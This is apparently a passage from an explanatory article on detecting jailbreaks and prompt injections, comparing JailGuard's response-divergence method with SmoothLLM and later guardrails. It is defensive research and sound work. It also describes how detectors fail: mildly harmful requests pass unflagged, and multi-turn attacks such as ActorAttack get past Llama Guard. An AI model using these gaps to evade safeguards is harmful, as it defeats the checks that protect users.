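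In an invented example with three copies, if every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.95, the largest divergence is about 0.001. If one answer is a refusal, with a similarity of only 0.5 to the other two, the largest divergence is about 0.22. JailGuard's threshold for text is 0.02, so one such answer is enough to raise an alarm, whereas in SmoothLLM's majority vote the other two would outvote it.

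Divergence alone misses an attack when every modified copy of it fails, because the model refuses all the copies in much the same words and the divergence is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule that flags any prompt for which all the answers contain a refusal.

JailGuard was tested on GPT-3.5 with 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 ordinary prompts. The table compares JailGuard's combined method with two of its simpler versions and with the most accurate version of SmoothLLM. The false positive rates are calculated from the other published figures.

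| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 45% | 6% |
| JailGuard, inserted punctuation | 66% | 8% |
| JailGuard, synonyms | 79% | 28% |
| JailGuard, combined | 86% | 14% |

SmoothLLM's detection rate is low partly because half the attacks in the test were injections, which its judge was not designed to recognise. JailGuard also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using 70% of the same data. JailGuard's combined method flags about one ordinary prompt in seven, which would be far too many for a public chatbot.

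The two simpler versions have the same tradeoff as the image squeezers. Adding punctuation rarely disturbs a benign prompt, but it also does little to disrupt an attack written as a long role-playing story. Replacing words with synonyms disrupts more attacks, but also more benign questions. The combined method uses punctuation, translation into another language and back, and random insertions concentrated in sentences that contain the prompt's most repeated words.

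Some false alarms occur because the model's answers vary from run to run, regardless of the modification. A model asked to suggest names for a group chat gives different names every time, so its answers diverge even if the copies are identical. Image detectors don't have this problem because an image classifier always gives the same output for the same image. Zhang and colleagues also found attacks that JailGuard missed because the request was only mildly harmful. The model treated every copy as an ordinary question and answered them all similarly.

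### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Response comparison is now one approach among many. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) list more than 40 guardrails for language models and describe four that rely on how answers change when the prompt does: JailGuard, MirrorShield, SmoothLLM and the semantic version of SmoothLLM. MirrorShield compares a prompt with safe prompts that have the same sentence structure. Most of the others assess the meaning of the prompt or answer directly, or examine the model's internal features.

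Wang and colleagues see an advantage in methods that exploit the weaknesses of jailbreaks, but warn that these methods can add delay. A guardrail that checks answers has to wait for the model to write them, and one that alters the prompt has to wait for several answers. Researchers still use these detectors for comparison. For example, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses JailGuard.

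Evidence about informed attackers is limited. SmoothLLM and JailGuard lost little or no protection against them in the original papers' tests, but stronger attacks might do better.

Attacks written in ordinary language can get past other kinds of guardrail too. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard, which reads the text once and makes no altered copies. Llama Guard reduced GCG's success rate from 13.0% to 2.0%, but ActorAttack's only from 16.3% to 16.2%. ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Each message can look harmless, so a detector that alters one message at a time may find nothing unstable in any of them.
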